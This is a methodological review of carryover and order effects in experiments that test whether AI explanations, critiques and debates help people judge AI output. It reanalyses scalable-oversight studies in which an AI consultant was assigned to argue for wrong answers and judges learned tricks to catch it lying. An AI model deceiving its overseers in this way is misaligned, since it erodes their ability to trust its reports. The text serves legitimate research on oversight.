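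Longer blocks make a first-period estimate more practical. In *ComplLLM* (2026), 232 people judged 28 online conversations in four blocks of seven, with a different kind of help, or none, in each block. The researchers randomly gave each person one of the 24 possible orders, so about 58 people would have started in each condition and judged seven conversations before seeing another.

Asking the same question twice can also cause carryover. *LLM4Trust* (2026) used 24-item questionnaires in which every question appeared once without an explanation and once with a language model's reasoning. Participants judged levels of trust, and the researchers hid the model's final answer so that people would read the reasoning carefully. A person who sees the explained version first may remember the reasoning when answering the other version, which would make explanations look less useful. If the unexplained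 version comes first, the person has already thought about the question before reading the explanation, which could make explanations look more useful.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a way to avoid both problems. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions and gave everyone the same four problems, so differences in difficulty could not favour any condition. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to check the answer themselves.

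The table sorts the main comparisons into the exposure classes defined earlier, with Truss and colleagues' study as an example of the checked class. These studies are examples and do not show how common each class is.

| Study | Comparison | Exposure class |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Before and after explanations | Fixed order |
| Hong and Roth | Before and after explanations | Fixed order |
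| *From Overload to Convergence* | Without and with decision support | Fixed order |
| *More Isn't Always Better* | Before and after advice on each case | Fixed order |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Two styles of explanation | Pooled only |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | With and without explanations | Pooled only |
| Truss and colleagues | With and without written explanations | Checked |
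| Buçinca and colleagues | With and without explanations | Not exposed |
| Colin and colleagues | Six explanation methods and two controls | Not exposed |
| Spillner and colleagues | Advice at once or after a first answer | Not exposed |
| *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* | Five explanation conditions | Not exposed |

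## Order and practice in tests of AI critiques and debates

A critique, a debate or a conversation with an assistant can teach people more than a list of features does. Someone who spends ten minutes questioning an AI about a claim may learn facts about the subject and more about how the AI argues. The control condition can teach them something too. Tests of debate often compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is right only half the time. Carryover biases that comparison if judges carry more or less from debates into consultancies than from consultancies into debates.

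### Debate or a single adviser

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* includes an experiment in which 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. The language model GPT-4o played either two debaters or a single consultant over three rounds, and the judges could ask it questions. They answered once before the first round and again at the end.

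The analysis covered 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Participants averaged 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies, which implies that all 68 judged consultancies but only about 51 judged debates. Most judges therefore worked in both conditions, so order and carryover effects could affect the comparison.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Difference in final accuracy | Difference in improvement |
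|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% | 10.1 points | 8.3 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% | 4.7 points | 2.0 points |

In the headline result, debate beat consultancy by 10 points, but judges in the debate sessions were already 1.8 points ahead before the AI had made any argument. Measured by how much judges improved, debate's advantage was 8.3 points overall and 2 points among sceptics.

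Chance could easily explain the early lead. Carryover could also contribute, because a judge's first answer about the tenth claim comes after nine sessions of argument about the same disease. A debate always includes the case for the right answer, but about half of the consultants argued only for the wrong one. Judges therefore probably took more useful knowledge from debates into consultancies than the reverse, which would make debate look less helpful than it is.

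The results could also be biased in debate's favour. Judges who got used to having an opponent point out errors might check a lone consultant's claims less carefully. The 17 or so judges who did only consultancies may also have been weaker, although the similar first answers suggest that this made little difference.

The paper's main statistical models account for differences between judges but not for how many sessions a judge had already completed. If the sessions were independent, debate's advantage would be about 3.2 standard errors from zero. By Liu and Zhang's formula, which assumes two counterbalanced periods, a carryover gap of roughly 8 points in debate's favour would then make that advantage non-significant.

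### Answers before and after one debate

Carro and colleagues avoided carryover between debates by giving each judge only one. The questions were about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), which matches 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92.

The researchers used questions that judges were unlikely to know the answers to, and argue that this lets them attribute the improvement directly to the debate. This choice of questions rules out prior knowledge as an explanation, but not the effect of answering twice. If each question had two possible answers, judges who guessed at random the second time would have reached 50%, which would account for more than half of the improvement.

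Carro and colleagues also describe the benefit as transferring to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this result is no real evidence of transfer. Transfer would matter for within-subject studies, because a debate that helps with neighbouring questions would also help people in a later control condition.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a design that avoids both carryover and the effect of answering twice. Some participants received open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend, and others received open consultancy plus an intervention.

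### Critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI asked paid labelers to find flaws in summaries of long texts. Some labelers also saw up to eight critiques written by a model much weaker than today's. When the writer of a summary had deliberately included a subtle flaw, labelers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

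Six labelers worked on each text, one in each of six conditions (three kinds of summary, with and without critiques). None of them had seen the text before, so they could not benefit from remembering it. However, a labeler who worked on several texts could do some with critiques and others without. Most of the model's critiques pointed out missing information, and labelers who had read a few of them might have started to look for omissions on their own. This would raise scores in the conditions without critiques and make the critiques look less useful.

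The labelers may have had little left to learn from the model's critiques, because the model had learned to write them from examples by the same pool of labelers. There is also little sign that the critiques made the labelers careless. The people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 71% of the labelers' critiques valid when the labelers had help and 73% when they did not.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tests longer chains, in which people critique an AI's answer or critique the AI's critique of an answer. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, people were right 53.1% of the time when they critiqued an answer and 56.3% when they critiqued a critique. On an English test, the average time fell from 22.4 minutes when people answered the questions themselves to 15.5 minutes when they critiqued the AI's critique. People's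 confidence rose with each level of critique.

The researchers conclude that recursive critiques make evaluation easier. If the same people saw the same questions at each level, familiarity would produce the same pattern of faster work, greater confidence and slightly better answers. The researchers' explanation is more convincing if different people worked at each level.

### What judges learn when they see the right answers

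Two early studies showed judges the correct answer after every case. This helps people find good strategies, but it also makes carryover more likely.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer 100 multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that often made mistakes, then a different 100 without it. One group answered specialist exam questions, and another answered questions about long stories, with five minutes for each question. On the exam questions, average accuracy was 75.4% with the chatbot and 57.2% without it; on the story questions, it was 76.8% with the chatbot and 48.6% without it.

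Bowman and colleagues point out that any learning would bias this comparison against the chatbot, because the unassisted questions came last. Fatigue or a habit of relying on the chatbot would bias it in the chatbot's favor, but these effects would have to be very large to explain differences of 18 and 28 points.

To check for learning, the researchers compared the two halves of the assisted work and found an average improvement of only 0.7 points. With about 400 answers in each half, the standard error is around 3 points, so the true improvement could have been 5 points or more. The check also measures how much better people got at using the chatbot, not what they carried over into the unassisted condition.

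Participants learned to trust the chatbot's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Such lessons are of little use to someone working alone. They matter more in debate studies, because even judges in the control condition have to deal with an adviser who may mislead them.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate and consultancy with 19 people who served as both debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science fiction story, and the judge had to answer a question about it without reading it. In 413 sessions, judges were right in 84% of debates between humans and 74% of consultancies with a human. When GPT-4 argued instead, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

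Participants also met regularly to discuss sessions that had gone wrong and shared ways of catching a dishonest AI. They suggested asking it to summarise the whole story or asking about the other answer, because its replies often revealed that it was lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, but 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues mainly attribute this to GPT-4 being bad at lying, but the shared tricks may have contributed. A trick learned in AI debates would also work in AI consultancies, the control condition, where it could raise judges' accuracy and hide a benefit of debate.

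Differences between judges fit this explanation. According to the researchers' statistical model, a judge one standard deviation below average would be right about 52% of the time with an AI consultant, and a judge one standard deviation above average about 97% of the time. For human debates, the range is only 79% to 90%. Some judges may have learned the tricks while others had not, but the estimate for AI consultants is imprecise because it is based on 76 consultancies.

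The conditions also started at different times. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers added consultancy only in June and AI debaters in July. Consultancy's later start could affect its comparison with human debate in both directions. Judges had more general experience by the time they saw consultancies, which would make debate look less helpful. But they had less practice with consultancy itself, and the consultants had spent months learning how to mislead judges, which would make debate look more helpful. The difference between human debate and human consultancy remained significant after the researchers accounted for who the judges were (p = 0.0487), but this analysis did not account for when the sessions took place.

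Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of story questions but gave judges no feedback after their initial training, to reduce learning. Twenty-one judges answered 47 questions over four weeks, and each judge saw a mix of debates and consultancies. Depending on the session, they either only read a transcript or could also question the AI. No judge saw the same story twice. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies.

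Before this test, judges had made 2,362 judgments in seven earlier batches, or about 112 each. They had probably already learned most of what they could from both formats, which should have kept practice effects during the test small. Accuracy in debates that judges only read stayed between 86% and 92% across the batches and the test, so there is no sign of a large practice effect, although the questions and models also changed. But even a judge's first consultancy in the test was subject to carryover from debates in the earlier batches.

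Khan and colleagues also compare debate with a baseline in which judges saw no transcript and were 60% accurate. The judges did this task on 24 different questions, starting three weeks after the main test began. By then they had two months of experience with this type of question and may have become better at guessing which answer was correct. If so, the 60% is too high and the comparison understates the benefit of debate.

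The table shows how these comparisons dealt with order and which way any bias is likely to run:

| Study | Judges | Comparison | Exposure | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 68 | Debate and consultancy | Pooled over all sessions | Probably against debate |
| Carro and colleagues | About 92 | Before and after one debate | Fixed order | For debate |
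| *Confirmation bias* | Separate groups | Consultancy with and without an intervention | Not exposed | None from order |
| Saunders and colleagues | 6 per text | With and without critiques | Pooled, if labelers switched conditions | Against critiques |
| Bowman and colleagues | 8 | With and without a chatbot | Fixed order | Against the chatbot from practice, for it from fatigue |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | Human debate and human consultancy | Mostly fixed order | Unclear |
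| Khan and colleagues | 21 | Debate and consultancy | Pooled over all sessions | Unclear, probably small |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | Debate and no transcript | Fixed order | Against debate |

### A few judges with many judgments

Because judging a debate takes time and training, researchers often rely on a small group of judges. The 953 judgments in Khan and colleagues' test came from 21 judges, an average of 45 each. If one judge is halfway through and discovers a better way to weigh the AI's quotations from the story, about 20 later judgments may change together.

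The same problem makes a first-period estimate almost useless. The 21 judges in that test worked in four formats (debate and consultancy, each with and without questions from the judge). If they had completed one format at a time in a balanced order, only about five would have started with each format.

In the study by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, while the others were right in about 80% of theirs. Removing the best judges always lowers an average, so 80% is not a better estimate than the 84% for all judges. But the two judged almost a quarter of the human debates, so how they had learned to judge has a large effect on the result.

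Bowman and colleagues had even fewer judges, with five on each task. They excluded one person from each group who scored far higher than the others without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories), explaining that the experiment required people who lacked the necessary skills or knowledge. However, excluding people for doing well in the control condition lowers the control average, which tends to increase the chatbot's apparent benefit. With four people left on each task, a change of 8 points in one person's accuracy would move the average by 2 points.

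### Long transcripts

Judging arguments also involves a lot of reading. Sessions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* took about 11 minutes each, so a judge who completed the average number of debates and consultancies spent nearly three hours on arguments about one disease.

Tiredness biases the comparison if one condition is more demanding than the other. In Michael and colleagues' study, human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and human consultancies 4.0. People who started with consultancies would be more tired when they reached the debates, so debate would look less helpful. Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by limiting every transcript to 900 words. Their judges do not seem to have minded the length much, since 44% of the 16 who answered a survey said more than three rounds would be useful.

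Both studies examined why judges made mistakes, and inattention contributed to mistakes in a similar share of debates and consultancies. In Michael and colleagues' human sessions, it played a part in 38% of the mistakes in debates and 20% of those in consultancies, but judges made fewer mistakes in debates. As a share of all sessions, inattention therefore contributed to a mistake in about 6% of debates and 5% of consultancies. The same calculation for Khan and colleagues gives 3% and 2%. These figures do not show whether lapses of attention became more frequent as judges completed more sessions.

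## Which designs give trustworthy estimates

Before choosing a design, researchers need to decide whose judgement they want to study. A bank deciding whether to give explanations to newly hired loan officers needs to know the effect on people who have never used them. If it is deciding whether to withdraw explanations from experienced officers, it needs to know how people who are used to explanations perform with and without them.

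These two effects can differ a lot. Suppose explanations raise a newcomer's accuracy from 60% to 70%, and 6 of those 10 points come from learning about the model's weaknesses, which people remember afterward. Suppose also that working without explanations teaches nothing. Someone who has already learned the weaknesses then scores 66% without explanations and 70% with them. The true effect is therefore 10 points for newcomers and 4 for experienced officers. A counterbalanced study would find 10 points in the first period and 4 in the second, and its pooled estimate of 7 would be wrong for both groups.

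### How many people each design needs

Suppose a tool improves scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. With two separate groups, the total number of people they need is

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 350

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

Measuring each person twice reduces this number by an amount that depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's two scores. Guo and Deng (2015), in *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment*, derive the variance of each design for tests of website changes at Microsoft. If scores vary equally in both sessions, their formulas give these multipliers:

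| Design | Multiplier | People needed if ρ = 0.5 | Sessions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 1 | 350 | 350 |
| Separate groups, adjusted for a baseline score | 1 − ρ² | 262 | 524 |
| Two-period within-subject | (1 − ρ)/2 | 88 | 176 |

The last column matters when researchers pay by the hour. A baseline test reduces the number of people needed by a quarter but adds a second session for each person, so it can cost more than recruiting larger groups.

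The within-subject design needs a quarter as many people as separate groups, assuming the carryover gap is zero. If the gap is −0.2 standard deviations because people retain something useful from the tool, the pooled estimate of a true effect of 0.3 falls by half the gap, to 0.2. With 88 people, the chance of detecting the effect falls from 80% to about 47%. Recruiting about 200 people would restore the power, but the estimate would still be a third too small.

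The savings also depend on the correlation, which is often below 0.5. Across 30 outcomes in the survey experiments that Liu and Zhang reviewed, a closely related measure had a median of 0.27. If the correlation were also 0.27, the baseline design would need 324 people and the within-subject design would need 128.

A stricter significance level raises all of these sample sizes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better guide, and requiring p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. At that threshold, with an effect of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5, the three designs would need 592, 444 and 148 people.

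### Separate groups with a baseline test

Separate groups are the safest way to estimate the effect on newcomers, because no participant has been in an earlier condition whose effects could carry over. Researchers must still assume that the groups don't influence each other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, warns that participants who know each other may share information and that people in the control group may use AI outside the test. In a study of explanations, for example, one participant could tell another that the model misjudges self-employed applicants.

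A baseline test makes the comparison more precise by accounting for differences in people's skill. Everyone first judges some applications without explanations. The researchers then randomly assign each person to continue without them or start using them. The people who continue without explanations are the control group that Hase and Bansal's before-and-after test lacked.

The required sample size depends on how researchers use the baseline score. Subtracting it from the later score multiplies the sample size by 2(1 − ρ), which leaves it unchanged at a correlation of 0.5 and increases it at lower correlations. Including the baseline score in a regression gives the multiplier in the table, 1 − ρ², which never increases the sample size.

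Researchers may already have a suitable score, in which case they don't need to run a separate test. Guo and Deng cite earlier work on website tests that used people's behaviour before the experiment to reduce the variance of one measure by 40–50%. A hospital might have records of how accurately each radiologist read scans last year.

It also avoids the risk that the test itself changes how people respond to the tool. Liu and Zhang argue that a shared first measurement may have the same average effect in both groups, which would not bias the comparison. But Ho and Min describe an experiment in which Clifford and colleagues told people that foreign aid takes up less than 1% of the US federal budget. The estimated effect on support for aid differed substantially depending on whether people had given their opinion before they saw the figure.

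If there is time for two sessions but no good reason for a baseline test, researchers can keep each person in the same condition for both. Guo and Deng's formulas give a multiplier of (1 + ρ)/2 for this design, so a correlation of 0.5 again requires 262 people. The design estimates the average effect over a longer period of use, including whatever people learn from the tool.

### Two orders, with the first period reported separately

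A counterbalanced study can give a trustworthy estimate for newcomers if it is large enough for the first period to be useful on its own. With 88 people, the first-period estimate has a 29% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. With 350 people, it has an 80% chance, and the pooled estimate's standard error is half that of the first-period estimate.

Testing everyone twice needs 350 people, as separate groups would, but the second period adds information without more recruiting. It does take more of each participant's time. The pooled estimate can provide stronger evidence of whether the tool helps at all, provided the researchers report how large a carryover gap would overturn it.

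Researchers should decide before seeing the data which estimate is their main result. If they want to know the effect on newcomers, it should be the first-period estimate, with the pooled estimate reported beside it. Using a carryover test to choose between the two would make the reported confidence interval unreliable, as the earlier calculations showed.

### Four sequences

Adding two groups that each stay in one condition lets researchers tell carryover apart from uneven practice, which they can't do with two orders alone. If A is the control condition and B is the tool, the four sequences are AA, BB, AB and BA. Guo and Deng call this the re-randomised design because it is equivalent to randomly assigning everyone again before the second period.

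In the loan example, the AA group shows whether a remembered lesson or practice raised unaided accuracy from 60% to 66%:

| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 if explanations teach a lasting lesson | Period 2 if practice improves unaided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 60% | 60% | 66% |
| AB | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| BA | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| BB | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Comparing BA with AA in the second period measures the carryover from the explanations. Comparing BB with BA answers the second bank's question, because both groups are used to explanations but only BB still has them.

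However, each of these comparisons uses only half of the participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting effect of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 390 people in each of the BA and AA groups, or nearly 1,600 across all four groups. A study with only AB and BA would need about 2,350 people to detect a carryover gap of that size. If carryover is the only question, researchers can leave out AB and BB and recruit about 790 people.

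Ho and Min favour randomising people again before the second period for another reason. If long explanations have tired some people, those people are equally likely to get either condition next, so their tiredness does not favour either condition. Researchers can also include the first condition in their statistical model, which is impossible with only two orders because the second condition is always the opposite of the first. But the model has to describe the carryover correctly. In the loan example, the lesson helps only when the explanations are absent, so a model that added the same carryover effect to both conditions would be wrong.

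Guo and Deng suggest dropping the carryover term from the model if it is not statistically significant. This has the same problem as the two-step procedure, so keeping the term is safer, even though it widens the confidence interval.

### Three or more conditions

Suppose researchers want to compare a feature list, similar past cases, counterfactual explanations and no explanation. Using all 24 possible orders requires many participants, so they might use a Latin square, a set of four orders in which each condition appears once in each position. A Williams design is a Latin square in which each condition also comes immediately after every other condition equally often.

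| Group | Simple Latin square | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | B, C, D, A | B, C, A, D |
| 3 | C, D, A, B | C, D, B, A |
| 4 | D, A, B, C | D, A, C, B |

In the simple square, B comes directly after A in three of the four groups, and C and D never do. If an effect of A lasts for only one period, it affects only B. In the Williams design, B, C and D each come directly after A once. With an odd number of conditions, a Williams design generally needs twice as many orders as conditions, so three conditions need all six possible orders.

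The Williams design is less helpful when people learn something that lasts for the rest of the session. Suppose people learn something from the feature list (A) that adds 6 points to their scores in every later condition. A comes before each of the other conditions in two of the four groups, so the averages for B, C and D all rise by 3 points. Comparisons among those three are still correct, but the estimated advantage of the feature list over no explanation is 3 points too small.

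The simple square does worse. A comes before B in three groups, before C in two and before D in one, which raises their averages by 4.5, 3 and 1.5 points. Similar past cases (B) would therefore look 3 points better compared with no explanation (D) than they really are, even though neither condition taught anyone anything.

A first-period estimate avoids these biases, but only a quarter of the participants start in each of the four conditions. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two of the conditions would require about 700 people in total. With fewer people, a Williams design is a reasonable choice for comparing explanation methods that participants probably learn similar amounts from. A separate control group is better for comparing these methods with showing no explanation.

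### Random assignment of each case

Researchers can also decide at random, case by case, whether a person gets the tool. The best-known example is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the research organisation Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR). In the trial, 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI.

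Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The design gave the researchers many comparisons from a few people whose time was expensive. Before each coin flip, they also asked the programmers to forecast how long the task would take. Tasks took 34% longer on average with AI, but judging by the forecasts, the tasks assigned to AI were slightly harder. Adjusting for the forecasts reduced the difference to 19%.

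Order could still have affected the result, because the programmers chose the order of their tasks after they knew which ones allowed AI. If they did the tasks without AI first, while they had more energy, work with AI would have looked slower than it was. Nobody reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues could not rule it out. A random order would have prevented it but made the work less natural.

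The researchers also checked whether the programmers were still learning to use AI. Leaving out up to the first eight AI tasks from each person made little difference to the result. But this check does not measure carryover into tasks without AI. Becker and colleagues say such carryover could arise if people's unaided skills weaken as they use AI more. AI would then look better because people had become worse at working without it.

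Assigning each task separately is easier to defend for programming with AI than for tests of explanations. Fixing one bug with AI usually teaches little that helps with a different bug, and the programmers had known their projects for an average of five years. In the loan study, by contrast, a lesson about the model's weaknesses applies to every later case. If each case were assigned separately and people learned that lesson from the first explained case or two, they would score about 66% on the remaining unexplained cases and 70% on the explained ones. The estimated effect would be about 4 points, compared with 7 from two counterbalanced periods and 10 from separate groups. More cases per person would only bring the estimate closer to 4.

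*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to choose the unit they randomise based on how cases or people can influence each other. They should randomise people if a person's memory of one case affects the next, and whole teams if colleagues share what they learn.

#### Why METR is changing the design

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, again assigning each task at random. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the 10 programmers who had been in the first trial (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time with AI (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI.

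The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One person completed none of the tasks assigned to the control condition. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks and people that AI was likely to help most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Programmers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running also found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

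METR is considering giving everyone fixed tasks, so that nobody can hold back the ones that suit AI. It is also considering assigning each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would reduce the selection of tasks, but METR expects even more people to refuse to take part, and the study would have less statistical power. Separate groups remove carryover but not every source of bias. Researchers who test popular tools also need to report how many people declined or dropped out in each condition.

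### Practice and washout

Unscored practice before the first period can reduce how much performance changes as people learn the task, such as how to read a loan application. Becker and colleagues, for example, gave programmers live training in the AI code editor Cursor before they started. Keeping the screen the same in both conditions, apart from the tool itself, also helps because people don't have to learn a new layout when they switch.

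What people practise affects which users the estimate applies to. If they practise without the tool, the first period still measures the tool's effect on newcomers. If everyone practises with explanations until they have learned what they can from them, the study measures the effect on experienced users. In the loan example, both orders would then show an effect of 4 points, with no carryover gap. That estimate is correct for the bank with experienced officers but not for the one with new recruits.

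A washout period cannot turn experienced users back into newcomers, because they would have to forget what they learned from using the tool. Frattini and colleagues make the same point about software engineering.

Researchers can instead use the gap between sessions to estimate carryover. Guo and Deng describe a washout in which everyone receives the control condition for this purpose. In the loan study, all 40 people would judge some new applications without explanations between the two periods. If those who had just used explanations scored 66% and the others 60%, the 6-point difference would estimate the lasting effect of the explanations. With 40 people the estimate would be imprecise, but it would give the researchers reason not to treat the pooled estimate as the effect on newcomers.

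### Analysis and reporting

For a study with two orders, Liu and Zhang recommend a regression that allows the effect of the tool to differ between the periods:

score = β₀ + β₁ × tool + β₂ × period 2 + β₃ × tool × period 2 + error

Here "tool" is 1 when the person has the tool and 0 otherwise, and "period 2" is 1 in the second period and 0 in the first. The coefficients give all the estimates discussed so far:

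| Estimate | Formula | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| First period | β₁ | 10 points |
| Second period | β₁ + β₃ | 4 points |
| Pooled | β₁ + β₃/2 | 7 points |
| Carryover gap | β₃ | −6 points |

A simpler regression with only the tool term gives the same pooled estimate if both orders have the same number of people. If one order has more people, the effect of practice no longer cancels out. Suppose two-thirds of the participants in the loan study start without explanations. The average difference is 10 points in that group and 4 in the other, so the simple regression gives 8 points, while the full one still gives 7. A paired *t*-test has the same flaw. Because dropout can make the groups unequal, the full regression is sensible even when they start out equal.

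Researchers should also cluster the standard errors by person, so that the analysis does not treat 1,600 answers from 40 people as independent, as several of the explanation studies described earlier did.

Reporting both the first-period and pooled estimates takes little space, as Liu and Zhang's reanalysis of the "welfare" experiment shows. The wording of the question lowered support by 0.289 scale points in the first period (standard error 0.070) and by 0.278 in the pooled data (standard error 0.033). The two estimates agree closely, and the smaller standard error shows how much precision the second period added.

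For future meta-analyses, researchers should also publish the average, the spread and the number of people for each order in each period. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting effects in their original units and in standard deviations, with confidence intervals and exact p-values. Its template for stating a result includes the population, the comparison and the period studied. For the loan study, this might read: "Among novices using explanations for the first time, accuracy over 20 applications was 10 percentage points higher than with predictions alone (95% confidence interval 1 to 19)." This wording makes it clear that the result does not apply to people who have used explanations for months.

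### When there are very few experts

With 12 radiologists, no design can reliably detect a modest effect. If the radiologists' scores in the two periods have a correlation of 0.5, a two-period study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. With separate groups, the effect would have to be about 1.6 standard deviations for the same chance. Because the samples are so small, the true thresholds are slightly higher than both figures.

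Ho and Min suggest discarding the second period and analysing the first with Fisher's exact test, which works with small numbers. But the difference between the groups would have to be extreme to be statistically significant. If 5 of the 6 radiologists with AI found a particular tumour and 1 of the 6 without AI did, the p-value would still be 0.08.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of how AI changes people's abilities should aim for rich description instead of statistical power. In its trial runs, volunteers were confused when the AI invented details about the laboratory equipment, which a single accuracy score might not have revealed. This is a good argument for watching closely how experts use a tool, but anyone deciding whether the tool improves judgement on average still needs a comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is more moderate,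 and asks that studies with small samples state clearly what they do and do not have the power to show.

In a study with a dozen experts, the most useful plan is probably to test everyone in both conditions with different cases in each, use both orders, and publish each person's results. The researchers can then report the pooled estimate as approximate and interview the experts about what they learned in the first condition and used in the second.

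| Situation | Suitable design | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on newcomers, participants easy to recruit | Separate groups | Difference between groups |
| Effect on newcomers, earlier scores available | Separate groups with a baseline score | Difference adjusted for the baseline |
| Before-and-after test of a tool | Add a group that repeats the task without it | Difference adjusted for the first score |
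| Effect on experienced users | Practice with the tool, then two orders | Pooled, with the first period beside it |
| How much people retain | Four sequences, or AA and BA alone | BA minus AA in period 2 |
| Several similar explanation methods | Williams design | Pooled, with the first period beside it |
| Unrelated tasks that teach little about each other | Random assignment of each task | Average difference, adjusted for difficulty |
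| Very few experts | Two orders with different cases | Each person's results and an approximate pooled estimate |
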